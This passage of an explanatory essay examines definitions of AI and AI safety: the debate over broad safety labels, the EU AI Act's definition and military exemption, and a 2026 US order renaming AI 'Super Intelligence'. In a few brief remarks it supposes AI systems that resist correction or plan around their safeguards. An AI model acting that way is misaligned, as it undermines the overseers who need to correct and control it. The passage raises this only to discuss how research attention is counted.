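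People who object to a broad "AI safety" label usually say it dilutes work on superintelligence. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on "AI safety", of which $9.5 million pays for image recognition that works in snow. Someone who saw only the total might think superintelligence was getting serious attention, when only $500,000 goes to studying systems that might resist correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began using the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is awkward but hard to mistake for work on problems like image recognition.

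The objection is persuasive about money and attention. But researchers might still learn something from the snow project, and Steinhardt may have been right that more of them would join by working on problems they could already see. A funder could answer the objection by reporting separately how much it spends on systems that plan around their safeguards.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A system can meet this definition whether or not it adapts after people start using it.

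The M9 meets most of this definition. It calculated an aim point without a person doing the arithmetic, and its output moved a gun. But the Act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. Bell Laboratories' engineers had defined every rule in the M9, so it would probably not count as AI.

Deep Blue might not count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on interpreting the Act's definition, and one of their examples of ordinary software is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by rules of thumb, without needing to learn from data. The small neural network that steered the Delft racing drone would be more likely to count because it learned how to fly. Whether a system meets the definition depends largely on how it gets from input to output, so excellent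 performance is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Even a targeting system that meets the definition is usually exempt from the Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army in Europe could use vision models like Maven's, which learned from examples, without following the Act's rules. If a company used the same software to inspect warehouses, the Act would apply to that use.

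The preamble justifies this exclusion partly on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states. The exclusion is a decision about who should make the rules, so it is not evidence about whether military systems are intelligent or safe. Because of it, enforcing the Act will produce little direct evidence about targeting systems.

### America's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and similar documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new term as a replacement for the old one. Giella quotes Trump as calling the new name "a much more accurate term".

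A week before the order, Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that "superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning. Bostrom's definition, for example, excludes every narrow machine. The order instead covers everything that an existing American law calls artificial intelligence. That law includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set.

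Read literally, Washington's definition of Super Intelligence covers the M9, a 1943 machine whose predictions moved a real gun. The same definition might also cover a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating to reach a temperature somebody has chosen. Under the European definition, the M9 probably isn't AI at all.

The order changed no machine's abilities, so it can't have made any of them more intelligent. Someone who thinks aiming requires no intelligence will still think so after an official renames the gun director. Neither government's definition mentions conversation. The American definition gives the same label to a language model that passes the Turing test and an image classifier that cannot write, so it doesn't help decide whether the test is a good one.

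The label also doesn't help in judging which lessons from one safety problem apply to another. Giella reports that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and that half of the 12 projects listed still had "AI" in their names. One of the projects concerns ways of separating materials. If it runs for years without an accident, officials could truthfully report a long record of safe Super Intelligence, but that record would be almost no evidence about the safety of a system that could plan around its safeguards.

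The order does not change the scope of existing laws. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them. It warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

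That definition could matter because some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the older sense. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes their target as one type of AI. Representative Ted Lieu has said that Congress will use "SI" only for language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. A ban would need its own definition, because a ban that used the order's could also cover devices as simple as thermostats.
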